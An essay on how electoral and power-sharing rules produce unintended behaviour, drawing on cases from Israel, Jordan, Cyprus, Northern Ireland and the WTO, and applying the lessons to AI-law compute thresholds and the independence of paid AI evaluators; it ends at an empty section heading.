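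The European averages overstate the harm, because governing parties tend to lose votes whether or not they change the rules, and a party with fewer votes usually gets a smaller bonus. Governing parties that left the rules alone lost 0.81 points, so a fairer estimate of the harm is about half a point. The effect on the bonus was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for each party's votes at the next election. That control may hide some real damage, since voters could have left a party because of its reform. The sample also mixes large reforms with very small ones, such as a redesigned ballot paper, but the large ones didn't help the governing parties either. Overall, this is good evidence that changing the rules rarely helps the party that does it, but only weak evidence that it hurts.

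### Why reformers gain so little

Polish parties were clearly thinking about seats when they changed electoral law. Benoit and Hayden (2004), in *Institutional change and persistence*, studied five rounds of Polish electoral reform using polls, parliamentary votes, committee transcripts and interviews, and found that each party's support for a law closely followed the number of seats it expected to win under it. Other motives may explain reforms elsewhere, since some governments change electoral law out of principle, or because a court or a referendum obliges them to.

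Parties often misjudged which electoral law would benefit them. *Do Parties Benefit from Electoral Manipulation?* (Kaminski 2002) estimates how Polish parties would have done under the electoral laws they debated between 1989 and 1993, and concludes that their efforts "were hardly rewarded". They backed the law that would have given them the most seats about as often as they backed its closest competitor. *Elections in Turkey* (Evci 2024) puts the Polish success rate at 48 per cent.

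Evci found much the same in Turkey, where parties' decisions about electoral rules between 1980 and 2018 were no better than random choices. In 2018 the governing AKP changed the law to let parties run in alliances. Evci simulated that year's election under the old law and estimated that the change cost the AKP 27 or 28 of the 600 seats. The simulation assumes that people would have voted the same way under either law. That assumption is reasonable for a small change in a threshold, but less so for a law that encourages parties to make new agreements.

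Governments may also reform when they are already in decline, so a smaller bonus can follow from a sensible decision. France's Socialists replaced a two-round system with proportional representation in 1985, before an election they expected to lose. Their bonus fell by 15.6 points, one of the largest drops in the European data, but they would probably have lost more seats under the old rules. The European averages don't measure what a party would have won without its reform. Kaminski and Evci do estimate this and still find results close to chance, so miscalculation is the best-supported explanation, at least for Poland and Turkey.

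The Russian edition of Kaminski's study (2005) lists what went wrong for the Polish parties. They lacked expertise in the methods, polls were biased during the transition from communism, and voters changed their minds. New parties and coalitions also appeared after a law was passed but before the election. The parties' manipulation became much more effective with practice. That is encouraging for designers who get several attempts, but the founders of an AI regulator may get only one.

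### Listing the people and their options

Many of these mistakes were about what other people would do, so a designer can begin with a list of those people. The following procedure works for an electoral law or an AI rule:

1. List everyone who must change their behaviour for the rule to reach its goal, everyone who bears a cost, and anyone who might appear later because of the rule.
2. For each of them, write down what they gain and lose by complying, in terms of whatever they care about, such as seats, money, time or access.
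3. Write down the cheapest way for them to keep the benefit or avoid the cost without breaking the rule.
4. If that pays better than complying, assume that some of them will do it, and work out whether the goal survives.
5. Go through the list again to see how everyone else would respond.

People can adapt to a rule in ways that look like full compliance. A 1993 reform in India reserved up to half of the posts heading local governments for women. According to Faguet, the upper-caste politicians behind it expected the posts to go largely to politicians' wives, whom they thought they could control. The reserved posts rotated, so a successful woman could not build a record in office, and local power brokers used no-confidence motions against women who disobeyed. An inspector counting women in office would have seen perfect compliance. The politicians' plan worked only in part, because some of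 these women have made independent decisions and controlled significant budgets.

### Israel's second ballot

Israel elects the 120 members of its parliament, the Knesset, from national party lists, and no party has ever won a majority. Before 1996 each voter had one vote, for a party, and party leaders then bargained over who would govern. In 1990 the two large parties, Labour and Likud, were almost equal in strength, and both courted a small ultra-Orthodox party whose support would decide the next prime minister. The bargaining caused a public outcry. Changing how Israelis elected the Knesset had proved politically impossible, so reformers took up a proposal from law professors at Tel Aviv University to give each voter a second vote, to elect the prime minister directly.

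*Experimenting with Constitutional Change* (Kretzmer, 2006) reports that the reformers expected the large parties to grow, because the serious candidates for prime minister would come from those parties and people who supported a candidate would also vote for that candidate's party. They also expected the small parties to lose bargaining power. Voters would already have chosen the prime minister, so the small parties could no longer give their support to whichever side offered them the most.

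The procedure above gives a different forecast. Consider a religious voter who likes a small party best but wants the Likud leader to be prime minister. With one vote, the safest choice was often Likud, because the largest party usually got to form the government. With two votes, this person could support both, choosing the Likud leader on one ballot and the small party on the other. The reform therefore removed a good reason to vote for a large party.

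Small parties could still trade their support before the election, and they endorsed candidates for prime minister in return for promises. A candidate needed half the votes to win in the first round, so candidates also had reason to offer rivals something for withdrawing. In 1996 Likud gave two smaller parties places on its own list so that their leaders would not run for prime minister. *How to Coerce a Multi-Dimensional System into a Undimensional Frame* (Zubida and Doron, 2009) reports that those two parties took ten of the list's 32 seats.

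Kretzmer's figures show how the Knesset changed. "Sectarian parties" here are those that represent one section of society, such as religious or immigrant voters.

| Election | Votes per person | Seats of largest party | Seats of two largest | Effective number of parties | Seats of sectarian parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | One | 44 | 76 | 4.46 (average for 1949–92) | 22 or fewer |
| 1996 | Two | 34 | 66 | About 5.6 | 34 |
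| 1999 | Two | 26 | 45 | 8.69 | 48 |
| 2003 | One | 38 | 57 | 6.17 | 41 |

Israel's direct election of the prime minister backfired, because the small parties it was meant to weaken more than doubled their seats. Ehud Barak won the 1999 contest for prime minister with 56 per cent of the vote, but his party held barely a fifth of the Knesset. Knesset members overturned many government decisions, and the finance committee rewrote the annual budgets. Barak lost his majority after peace talks with the Palestinians failed in 2000, and resigned. Ariel Sharon won a special election in 2001, and the Knesset then abolished direct election and went back to giving each voter a single vote.

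Supporters of the reform said the Knesset had spoiled their plan by letting 61 members remove a prime minister instead of 70. Kretzmer doubts that the higher threshold would have helped, and it could hardly have stopped people from splitting their votes, since both versions gave them two. The supporters also blamed demographic change and long-term political trends. Kenig, Rahat and Hazan, in *The political consequences of the introduction and the repeal*, tested the second explanation by comparing elections before, during and after the experiment. Vote splitting appeared with the second ballot and declined after it was abolished, which a steady trend would not explain. But the two large parties didn't fully recover in 2003, so trends may have contributed, or the small parties may have kept some of the voters they had gained.

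The outcome was foreseeable. Most of Israel's leading political scientists had opposed the reform, often with predictions that Kretzmer calls "not far off the mark". We can't infer from one famous case how often such experts are right, but the designers could have answered the relevant question in 1992 by asking voters what they would do with a second ballot.

The reformers also made one correct prediction about behaviour. Under their law, a successful vote of no confidence would end the Knesset's term as well as the prime minister's. They expected members to hesitate to risk their own seats, and members did hesitate, even after Barak had lost his majority. That forecast concerned a single group whose members obviously stood to lose something themselves, whereas the forecast about large parties assumed that voters would keep using their party vote to choose a prime minister when they no longer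 needed to.

### Jordan and Poland in 1993

King Hussein of Jordan predicted voters' behaviour more accurately. In the 1989 election, each voter had as many votes as their district had seats. Many apparently gave their first vote or two to relatives and the rest to the Muslim Brotherhood, the country's best-organised political movement. The ACE Project cites estimates that the Brotherhood won about 30 per cent of the seats with less than 20 per cent of the votes, while supporters of the monarchy won only 40 per cent of the seats with nearly 60 per cent of the votes.

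Hussein believed that most voters put family before ideology, so in 1993, after he had dismissed parliament, his government cut them to one vote each by emergency decree. Amawi's *The 1993 elections in Jordan* describes how the change also ended an arrangement that had helped the Brotherhood. In districts with a reserved Christian seat, the Brotherhood had told its supporters to give one of their votes to a friendly Christian candidate. With a single vote, they could no longer do that without giving up their vote for the Brotherhood's own candidate.

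The rule worked as the king intended. The Brotherhood's new party won 20 per cent of the seats with about 17 per cent of the votes, and independent monarchists won 60 per cent of the seats with 58 per cent of the votes. Other things had changed since 1989, including the end of a long ban on parties, but the shift closely matches the mechanism. Unequal districts also favoured the monarchy. One part of Amman had three seats, while Irbid, with about the same population, had nine. But unequal districts had favoured the monarchy in 1989 too, so they can't explain the change.

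The trouble came from the candidates, because if people will vote only for their relatives, every clan has a reason to run its own candidate, and a clan that runs two may lose both seats. Diepenbrock (2016), in *Jordanian election law changes led to wasted votes, professor says*, reports the political scientist Gail Buttorff's study of Jordan's elections from 1993 to 2013. Too many candidates ran in many districts, and most citizens voted for losers. By 2010 even the tribal elites the rule was supposed to help were unhappy with it. Good Authority's *How Jordan's election revealed enduring weaknesses in its political system* reports that Jordan dropped the single vote for its 2016 election, after critics had blamed it for the country's weak parties.

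Poland's 1993 electoral law showed the opposite pattern, working badly in the first election and better in the second. It required parties to win 5 per cent of the national vote to get seats, and coalitions to win 8 per cent. It also created smaller districts and a counting formula that favours large parties. The law produced the less fragmented parliament its drafters wanted. But many small parties still ran separately, probably because some leaders would lose their positions in a merger and each leader on the right could hope that the others would give way.

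The ACE Project calls the law "self-destructive" for some of the parties that voted for it. Parties that missed the thresholds, mostly on the right, received 34 per cent of all votes. The left-wing coalition that formed the government won 66 per cent of the seats with 36 per cent of the votes. *Spoiler Effects in Proportional Representation* (2018) attributes the return of the former communists partly to competition among these right-wing parties. By 1997 several of them had united, and they won the most votes under the same rules. The share of votes cast for parties that won no seats fell to about 12 per cent.

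The verdict on both laws, as on Uruguay's second round, depends on the year in which one judges them.

### Who falls under an AI law

Most laws on advanced AI apply only to developers above a certain size. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defines a threshold as a simple rule that compares a measurable quantity with a fixed value and puts everyone above that value under more scrutiny. The usual quantity is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Lawmakers use compute as a rough substitute for danger, which they can't measure directly.

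The European Union sets its training-compute threshold at 10^25 operations, while California and New York set theirs at 10^26 (Rijo, *Explaining frontier model*, 2026). New York's law, the RAISE Act, also has a revenue threshold of $500 million a year. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that the companies it covers must register by 1 January 2027 and report safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. California's law took effect in January 2026, and a similar Illinois law takes effect in 2027. All three states require some mix of transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

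The table applies the procedure to these thresholds.

| Who | Gain from complying | Gain from adapting | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer far above the line | No fines, and more trust from customers | Little from shrinking its models, more from influencing where the line goes | Public dispute over the line is under way |
| Developer close to the line | More trust from customers | Avoids the duties by training with slightly less compute | Predicted |
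| Company that builds on someone else's model | More trust from customers | Its own training may be too small to count | Predicted |
| Well-funded laboratory with little revenue | None, where a revenue line exempts it | None needed | Follows from the rule itself |

The largest developers have little reason to stay below a compute threshold. Leading models use roughly 10^27 operations, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, so a developer that wanted to avoid a $1 million fine by staying under New York's threshold would have to train with about a tenth of the compute and accept a much less capable model.

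Those affected would do better to argue about where the threshold should be. On 30 November 2026 David Sacks, formerly an AI adviser in the Trump administration, criticised a proposed federal threshold of 10^25 operations, saying it would burden smaller developers and could give the richest laboratories an advantage. His criticism shows that the threshold is disputed, but it doesn't establish that any company is seeking a lower one to hurt its rivals.

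Developers near a threshold have more to gain from technical adaptation. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that every existing threshold counts training compute and none attaches duties to the compute a model uses when it answers questions. In principle, a developer could train a smaller model, or build on an existing one, and make up the difference by letting the model compute for longer on each answer. Regulators would struggle to notice because, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), no regime has an independent technical way to check the training compute that developers declare.

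This adaptation is a prediction, and it would be hard to confirm even if it happened. Developers already use more compute to generate answers because this makes the answers better, so a shift in that direction wouldn't show that they wanted to avoid the law. In other fields, researchers look for a cluster just below a threshold, such as the French firms that cluster at 49 employees because many legal duties begin at 50. Too few companies train frontier models for such a pattern to stand out, so a regulator would need internal records of why a developer chose a particular size.

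A fixed compute threshold also becomes less selective over time, even when nobody is trying to avoid it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* estimates that frontier training compute doubles about every six months. At that rate it grows tenfold in around 20 months, which is the gap between the European and Californian thresholds. More developers cross the threshold each year, including some whose models are no longer near the frontier. Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that a threshold set too broadly imposes needless regulation on relatively harmless models. Updating the threshold regularly would solve this, but would give developers a reason to lobby at every update.

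Revenue is harder to manipulate than compute, because accountants already check it and few companies would turn away customers to escape a reporting duty. But a revenue test would miss a laboratory that raises billions from investors and trains a powerful model before it sells anything. If a law covers only developers above both the compute and revenue thresholds, a developer can escape by staying below either one. If exceeding either threshold is enough, escape is harder, but the law also covers large companies with modest models and small companies with large ones.

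### Evaluators whom the developer pays

Some proposals rely on outside evaluators to check whether a developer's models and safety practices are as good as it claims. A favourable report is valuable to the developer because customers and regulators will trust it. If they cannot tell an honest evaluator from a lenient one, a developer that chooses and pays its own evaluator has a reason to pick a lenient one, because a favourable report is then easier to get and just as valuable.

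The evaluator has reasons to be honest and reasons to be lenient. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that auditors' reputations depend almost entirely on the quality and integrity of their work. This gives them a strong reason to be careful when mistakes come to light, but a weaker one when the failure is rare and severe, since it may not happen until years after a careless report, if at all. Meanwhile, the evaluator's next contract depends on the client's goodwill.

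Some of this dependence is already visible. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) documents that developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form, and that researchers who probe models without permission risk losing access or facing legal threats. *Frontier AI Auditing* adds that many experts on frontier AI own shares in the companies they might assess. The claim that paid evaluators soften their findings about AI is still mostly a prediction.

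The best evidence that auditors might report more truthfully if the companies they audit didn't choose and pay them comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid their own environmental auditors, who often reported emissions just under the legal limit when the true figure was above it. Esther Duflo and three other economists worked with the state regulator to test an alternative. They assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a common fund and had other inspectors recheck some of the readings. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and their factories cut pollution. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it didn't isolate the effect of who paid the auditors. The results also may not carry over to AI, since measuring emissions is much simpler than judging whether a model is safe.

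Proposals for AI tend to be milder. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends public registers of conflicts of interest, a waiting period before staff move between auditors and the companies they audit, and limits on selling those companies other services. It notes that AEF-1, the first set of standards for evaluating frontier AI, requires evaluators to disclose financial dependence. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) would also give evaluators full control over what they write and forbid payments that depend on the result.

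Even if payment by result is banned, a developer can choose a different evaluator next year, so every contract depends partly on the last result, whatever the written terms say. Disclosure would inform readers of this incentive but not remove it. Longer fixed terms would weaken it, and letting a regulator assign the evaluator would remove most of it, though evaluators might then try to please the regulator. Excluding everyone with past ties to a developer would go too far, since *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes a blanket exclusion as impractical and probably undesirable.

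Even an evaluator with no financial ties to the developer needs information that only the developer has. A developer that expects bad news can limit access, answer slowly or withhold documents, and then point out that the evaluator found no serious problem. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes requiring companies to share what evaluators need, and letting evaluators report "insufficient evidence" as a valid finding, so that a developer can't pass by withholding information. For this to work, the finding must have a consequence that the developer wants to avoid, such as a delayed release. Otherwise a developer with a dangerous model would still prefer "insufficient evidence" to a failed assessment.

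## Deciding whose consent is needed

A developer that can withhold documents has an informal veto over its own evaluation. The founders of an institution must also decide who takes part in it and who gets a formal veto. Political scientists have debated this for half a century in the context of divided societies, where people who lose control of the state can also lose their jobs, land or lives. The two main proposals are Lijphart's, to give groups guarantees that include a veto for each, and Horowitz's, to reward leaders who seek support outside their own group.

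The founders of an AI governance body face a similar choice. They could reserve board seats for the governments with the largest AI industries, or for developers and their critics. Or they could require the chair to win votes from several of these groups, which favours candidates that none of the groups fears.

### Lijphart's four guarantees

Lijphart started from the Netherlands, where Catholics, Protestants and secular voters long had separate schools, newspapers and trade unions, and where democracy was stable all the same. He credited the groups' leaders, who struck bargains with each other while their followers lived apart. Consociation, as he called it, has four elements, and he claimed a mechanism for each:

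- **Grand coalition.** Leaders of all the main groups sit in the government. Nobody risks losing everything at an election, and leaders who meet regularly can trade concessions in private.
- **Mutual veto.** Each group can block decisions that touch its vital interests. Lijphart expected groups to use the veto rarely, because their rivals could retaliate with their own, and because having it would make people feel safe.
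- **Proportionality.** Each group gets seats, public jobs and money in line with its size. A formula settles quarrels that would otherwise return with every appointment.
- **Autonomy.** Each group runs its own schools and other internal affairs, so fewer decisions need everybody's agreement.

In Lijphart's early work these practices were largely habits. Bormann, Cederman and colleagues, in *Power-sharing*, point out that Swiss parties share power in a grand coalition although the constitution doesn't require it. Lijphart turned to formal rules later, partly because he wanted to advise governments. The change matters for prediction because a quota fills cabinet posts as a direct effect, but restraint in using a veto is a behavioural response, and the scheme doesn't work without that restraint.

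### Horowitz's objections and vote pooling

Horowitz, in *Ethnic Groups in Conflict* (1985), doubted that leaders would behave this way. A leader who compromises may lose followers to a rival who promises not to, which is called outbidding. A party with a guaranteed place needs no votes from other groups, so moderation doesn't help it at elections. A majority that can win power alone also has little reason to accept the arrangement. Horowitz thought the arrangement had worked for the Dutch because their divisions were milder than those in much of Asia and Africa. Wucherpfennig, in *Executive Power Sharing in the Face of Civil War*, reports other critics' objections that permanent roles for groups can harden the divisions between them, and that rewarding rebels with a share of power can encourage others to rebel.

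Horowitz instead proposed vote pooling, which makes politicians depend on voters from other groups. One version uses the alternative vote, in which voters rank the candidates. If nobody has a majority, officials eliminate the candidate with the fewest votes and pass each of those ballots to the voter's next choice. Suppose a hardliner and a moderate from the larger group get 36 and 34 per cent of first choices, and a candidate from the smaller group gets 30. The hardliner would win under a simple plurality rule. Under the alternative vote, the smaller group's candidate drops out, and if those voters all rank the moderate second, the moderate wins by 64 to 36. A moderate who foresees this has a reason to offer those voters something before the election. Nigeria's 1979 constitution also aimed to make politicians depend on other groups' voters, by requiring a winning presidential candidate to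 get a quarter of the vote in at least two thirds of the states.

Lijphart replied that vote pooling makes a minority choose between the majority's politicians when it could have its own. He also doubted that voters in a bitterly divided country would rank the other side's candidates, and noted that few countries had tried vote pooling. He argued that parties in a grand coalition have to compromise to stay in office. Horowitz's supporters could answer that few severely divided countries have lasting consociations either, and that parties which needed each other's voters to get elected have more reason to stay together afterwards.

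### Cyprus, Lebanon and Bosnia

Cyprus became independent in 1960 with one of the most detailed power-sharing constitutions ever written. Greece and Turkey had agreed its main points in Zurich the year before, and the leaders of the two Cypriot communities accepted them under pressure. The constitution was meant to stop the Greek Cypriots from outvoting the Turkish Cypriots, who made up about 18 per cent of the population. The Turkish Cypriots received 30 per cent of cabinet posts, parliamentary seats and civil-service jobs, and 40 per cent of the army. The Greek Cypriot president and the Turkish Cypriot vice-president could each veto decisions on defence and foreign affairs.

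The most damaging rule required tax bills to win separate majorities among the members from each community. In 1961 Turkish Cypriot members used this power to press for faster progress on the civil-service quota, and the republic lost its legal basis for collecting income tax. The vice-president vetoed a plan for an integrated army, so Cyprus never formed the army its constitution described. The communities also disagreed over separate town councils, and the Greek Cypriot leadership ignored a constitutional court ruling against it. In November 1963 President Makarios proposed thirteen amendments that would have removed the vetoes and the separate majorities. Fighting broke out in December and killed more than 500 people over the following months, and Turkish Cypriots left the government.

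Cyprus is strong evidence against Lijphart's prediction that groups will use vetoes sparingly, but weaker evidence that the vetoes caused the war. Many Greek Cypriots wanted union with Greece and many Turkish Cypriots wanted partition, so neither leadership had much to lose if the republic failed. Lijphart thought a consociation of two groups was difficult when one was four times the size of the other, because the larger group would always hope to govern alone.

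Lebanon's version lasted longer. Under an unwritten pact of 1943, the president is a Maronite Christian, the prime minister a Sunni Muslim and the speaker of parliament a Shia Muslim. Christians received six parliamentary seats for every five held by Muslims. The pact was meant to keep either side from dominating. Apart from a short conflict in 1958, the country was largely at peace for three decades.

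The important quota here was the six-to-five ratio, which politicians had derived from a 1932 census. The Muslim population grew faster, but governments never held another census because it would have reopened the bargain. Muslim and left-wing parties demanded a larger share, Palestinian armed groups became a force in the country, and in 1975 a civil war began that killed perhaps 150,000 people. Lijphart's defenders blame the region's wars more than the pact. They are partly right, but the outdated ratio made it harder to respond to these pressures.

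The 1989 peace agreement gave Christians and Muslims equal numbers of seats in parliament and half the cabinet each. It also created new ways to stop the state from functioning. A government falls if more than a third of its ministers resign, so parties fight to control a "blocking third". Prime Minister Saad Hariri's government fell in January 2011 when eleven of its thirty ministers resigned. Two thirds of parliament must attend before it can elect a president, so a large minority can leave the post empty by staying away. Lebanon had no president for 29 months from May 2014, and for 26 months from October 2022, during one of the worst economic collapses in modern history.

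The 1995 peace accords ended a war in Bosnia that had killed around 100,000 people, and were meant to prevent any community from ruling the others. The well-known vital-interest veto has mattered less than another rule, entity voting, which members of parliament have used to block many more bills. Bosnia consists of two entities, one mainly Serb and the other mainly Bosniak and Croat. Two thirds of the lower-house members from either entity can defeat a bill without having to claim that a vital interest is at stake.

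The war has not resumed, but NATO sent about 60,000 troops in the first year, so the constitution isn't the only reason. Since 1997 an international official, the High Representative, has also had the power to impose laws despite vetoes and to dismiss officials. When Bosnian politicians failed to agree on a flag, he chose one. This kept the state functioning, but it also made obstruction easier, since politicians could refuse a compromise and let a foreigner take the blame.

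Bosnia's quotas also had the side effect of excluding other groups from the presidency. Only Bosniaks, Croats and Serbs may serve, so Dervo Sejdić, who is Roma, and Jakob Finci, who is Jewish, could not stand. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in their favour in 2009. Fifteen years later the restriction was still in force, because changing it required the agreement of the groups that benefited from it.

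### Northern Ireland

The Good Friday Agreement of 1998 provided for unionists, who want to stay in the United Kingdom, and nationalists, who want a united Ireland, to govern Northern Ireland together. A formula distributes ministries among the larger parties. The First Minister and deputy First Minister lead the government jointly with equal powers, and each side fills one of the two posts.

Two vetoes protect the communities. If thirty members of the Assembly sign a "petition of concern", a measure needs substantial support from both sides to pass. Parties have used petitions for purposes well beyond protecting communities. In 2015 the Democratic Unionist Party (DUP) used one to block same-sex marriage, even though a narrow majority had voted for it. The second veto has done far more harm. If either joint leader resigns, the other loses office too, and a party can prevent a new executive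 from forming by refusing to nominate anyone.

Britain transferred power to the new institutions on 2 December 1999. The table lists the periods when they were suspended or had no working executive.

| Period | Immediate cause | Days |
|---|---|---|
| 12 February to 30 May 2000 | Dispute over the IRA's weapons | 108 |
| One day each in August and September 2001 | Britain bought time to find a First Minister | 2 |
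| 14 October 2002 to 8 May 2007 | Allegations of an IRA spy ring | 1,667 |
| 9 January 2017 to 11 January 2020 | Sinn Féin's deputy First Minister resigned over a heating-subsidy scandal | 1,097 |
| 3 February 2022 to 3 February 2024 | The DUP's First Minister resigned over post-Brexit trade rules | 730 |

The institutions did not function for a total of 3,604 days, or 39 per cent of the 9,132 days in their first 25 years, to 2 December 2024. After the last two collapses, some ministers stayed on for a while with reduced powers. Leaving those months out of the total lowers the figure to about 36 per cent. Each further year without a collapse lowers either figure by about 1.5 percentage points.

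Violence fell over the same period. The conflict had killed about 3,500 people in three decades, or more than 100 a year, but since the early 2000s annual deaths have usually been in single figures. The peace process was therefore one of the most successful in the world, although the institution was out of operation for more than a third of the time.

Most of the fall in killings came with the ceasefires of 1994, before the new institutions existed, so their daily work was not what kept people alive. Killings fell from about 90 in 1993 to 9 in 1995. The IRA finished giving up its weapons in September 2005, in the middle of the institutions' longest suspension. The prospect of a guaranteed share of power may still have mattered a great deal, because it gave Sinn Féin, the party linked to the IRA, something to gain from politics. But the number of days the institutions were working would have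 been a badly misleading measure of peace.

This record partly supports both theorists. The outbidding Horowitz expected happened in 2003, when the DUP and Sinn Féin overtook the more moderate parties that had negotiated the agreement. In 2007 these two hardline parties formed a government together, as one would expect from Lijphart's argument about the attraction of office.

In Cyprus, Lebanon and Northern Ireland, the most damaging vetoes covered money, appointments or the existence of the government. A group that can leave the top office empty can halt all government business rather than a single bill, even when its quarrel is about something else, such as a trade treaty. A few famous cases can't show how often such rules cause paralysis, but the mechanism is simple enough that a designer should expect it.

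### Vote pooling in Fiji and Papua New Guinea

Fiji's 1997 constitution applied Horowitz's approach in a country divided between indigenous Fijians and the descendants of Indian labourers. It introduced the alternative vote, which reformers hoped would lead moderates from the two communities to exchange second preferences and govern together. It also included a consociational guarantee that any party with at least a tenth of the seats had a right to cabinet posts. Because the constitution combined the two approaches, Fiji is an unclear test of both theories.

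The first election, in May 1999, went badly for the moderates. Sitiveni Rabuka and Jai Ram Reddy, the Fijian and Indian leaders who had negotiated the constitution, campaigned as allies. Reddy's party won about a third of the votes in the seats reserved for Indian voters but no seats in parliament. The Labour Party, whose support was mainly Indian, won 37 of the 71 seats, and its leader, Mahendra Chaudhry, became the first prime minister of Indian descent. A year later, gunmen led by George Speight took him hostage in parliament, and his government fell.

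The ballot paper helps to explain the result. Voters could rank the candidates themselves or tick one box to accept their party's ranking, and more than 90 per cent ticked the box. Party officials therefore controlled most of the preferences and often used them against their closest rivals. Voters' willingness to support a moderate from the other community had little effect.

Horowitz's defenders reply, with good reason, that the mechanism could not have operated in nearly two thirds of the seats. The commission that designed the system had recommended 45 open seats, in which everyone would vote together, and 25 reserved for separate communities, but parliament adopted 25 open seats and 46 reserved ones. Every voter in a reserved seat belongs to the same community, so a candidate has nobody from another group to appeal to.

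The cabinet guarantee worked little better. After the 2001 election, Prime Minister Laisenia Qarase refused to include Labour on acceptable terms, and the courts ruled against him. He formed a cabinet with Labour ministers in 2006, but the army overthrew it that December.

The best case for vote pooling comes from Papua New Guinea. The country has more than 800 languages, and many voters support a candidate from their own clan. Under the alternative vote, which it used for three elections from 1964 to 1972, no clan was large enough to win a typical district alone, so candidates campaigned in their rivals' villages for second preferences, and some formed alliances. The country switched to plurality voting at independence in 1975. A candidate could then win by mobilising one clan while the others split their votes, and many more people ran. By 2002 more than half the winners had less than 20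 per cent of the vote, and election violence in the Highlands killed around 100 people.

A new version of the alternative vote, in which voters rank three candidates, came into use at the 2007 general election. Winners had broader support and the election was calmer, though the government deployed many more police and soldiers. The calm did not last, and observers led by the Australian National University counted 204 election-related deaths in 2017. Early elections under the alternative vote also make the system look better than it was, because Australia still governed the territory and a seat in parliament was worth less than it later became.

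Pooling therefore isn't a robust design choice by the definition used here. It seems to need mixed electorates, several competitors within each group and no group that can win alone. An AI body could meet those conditions more easily than a country, because its founders choose the electorate. A rule that the chair must win two thirds of a board's votes encourages compromise unless one bloc holds two thirds and can elect the chair alone.

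### Whether formal rules lead to real sharing

Statistical studies of power-sharing have reached contradictory conclusions. Most compared constitutional clauses with civil wars without checking whether anyone then shared power, and Bormann and colleagues suspected that this explained the contradictions. Signatories often don't carry out what they agreed. An earlier study by Jarstad and Nilsson found that parties to peace agreements implemented about 75 per cent of the political pacts, 55 per cent of the territorial ones and 34.5 per cent of the military ones.

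To fill in the missing step, the seven researchers combined two datasets. One records the formal rules of 180 countries each year from 1975 to 2010, including mandatory coalitions, mutual vetoes and reserved posts. The other records which ethnic groups held real power in the executive, leaving out token ministers. They counted a new civil war when fighting killed at least 25 people in a year, following two years without fighting. They then estimated how far the rules changed actual inclusion, and how far inclusion changed the risk of war. Multiplying the two estimates gives roughly the part of a rule's effect on that risk that comes through actual inclusion. Any remainder must work in another way, such as through hopes for the future.

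Formal rules made governments more inclusive but had no significant effect on ethnic civil war overall, because greater inclusion made rebellion by excluded groups less likely and fighting between partners in government more likely. Moving from no inclusive rules to the full set lowered the yearly probability of rebellion by excluded groups by 0.017 percentage points and raised that of war between partners by 0.023 points. Taken literally, that increase means one extra war in about 4,300 years of a country's history. The sample contained only 35 wars with excluded groups and 15 between partners, so the direction of these effects is better established than their size.

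Giving regions their own powers, the other arrangement they tested, slightly reduced the risk of ethnic war by increasing the number of people with real self-rule. For both arrangements, nearly all of the detectable effect of the formal rules came from the actual power-sharing they produced. When the researchers reversed the order and treated formal rules as a result of actual power-sharing, the rules explained almost none of the effect. Formal rules therefore do very little if nobody applies them, and leaders who share power without such rules may reduce the risk of war nearly as much.

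These results still face the selection problem. Governments may include the groups most likely to rebel in order to placate them, which would make power-sharing look less effective at preventing conflict than it is. Or they may exclude dangerous groups for fear of a coup, which would make it look more effective. Wucherpfennig tried to correct for both biases by modelling how governments choose which groups to include.

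In his model, a government first decides whether to share power with a group, and the group then decides whether to fight. Suppose control of the state is worth 1, the group would win a war with probability 0.4, and fighting would reduce its payoff by 0.1. The group expects 0.3 from war and nothing from peaceful exclusion, so it will fight if excluded. Now suppose the government offers a share worth 0.5, but the group discounts the promise because the government could break it. If the group discounts it by half, the offer is worth 0.25 and the group still fights. If it discounts it by 20 per cent, the offer is worth 0.4 and the group accepts. Whether the same offer prevents a war therefore depends on how much the group believes the promise. A veto may be useful mainly because it makes the promise more believable.

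Wucherpfennig built this reasoning into a statistical model and applied it to ethnic groups worldwide. Governments did appear to share power in anticipation of conflict. After allowing for that, he found that sharing power reduced civil conflict, and concluded that the critics "have overstated the case". His estimate depends on a simple model in which both sides know each other's strength, which real governments and rebels often misjudge. The estimate concerns actual power-sharing, so it doesn't conflict with the weak overall result for formal rules. Together, the two studies support giving dangerous outsiders a real place in government, but they don't show that every guaranteed place should come with a veto.

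### How one country stopped the Appellate Body

The World Trade Organization shows how a badly placed veto can harm a technical body in peacetime. From 1995, a panel ruled first on trade disputes between members, and the loser could appeal to the Appellate Body. This body had seven members serving four-year terms, renewable once, and three of them heard each case.

Under the previous system, a losing country could block the decision against it. The founders reversed this rule, so that a ruling takes effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. But they left the appointment of judges to ordinary consensus, so a single country can block an appointment by objecting. Presumably they wanted judges everyone could accept, and the arrangement worked reasonably well for about twenty years.

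The United States came to believe the Appellate Body was exceeding its powers, treating its past rulings as binding, and missing its deadlines. It could not easily overturn the rulings, but it could block appointments to the body. It blocked a South Korean member's reappointment in 2016 and all appointments from 2017. As terms expired, the body shrank, and on 10 December 2019 it went from three members to one, too few to hear a new appeal. The last member left a year later.

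The failure also weakened the panel stage, because a country that loses before a panel can appeal to a body with no judges, and the ruling has no legal force while the appeal is pending. Indonesia did this in 2022 after the European Union won a case against it over nickel exports. The EU, China and others set up a substitute appeal procedure, but it binds only those who join. More than five years after the appeal body stopped working, the United States was still blocking appointments that about 130 members had asked for.

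A rule keeping the WTO's Appellate Body members in office until they were replaced could have prevented most of this. The International Court of Justice has such a rule for its judges, so a deadlock over appointments would not empty its bench as it did the WTO's. When a rule requires consent, the designer also needs to decide what happens if someone refuses, because that determines who gains from refusing.

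### Consent rules in two international AI bodies

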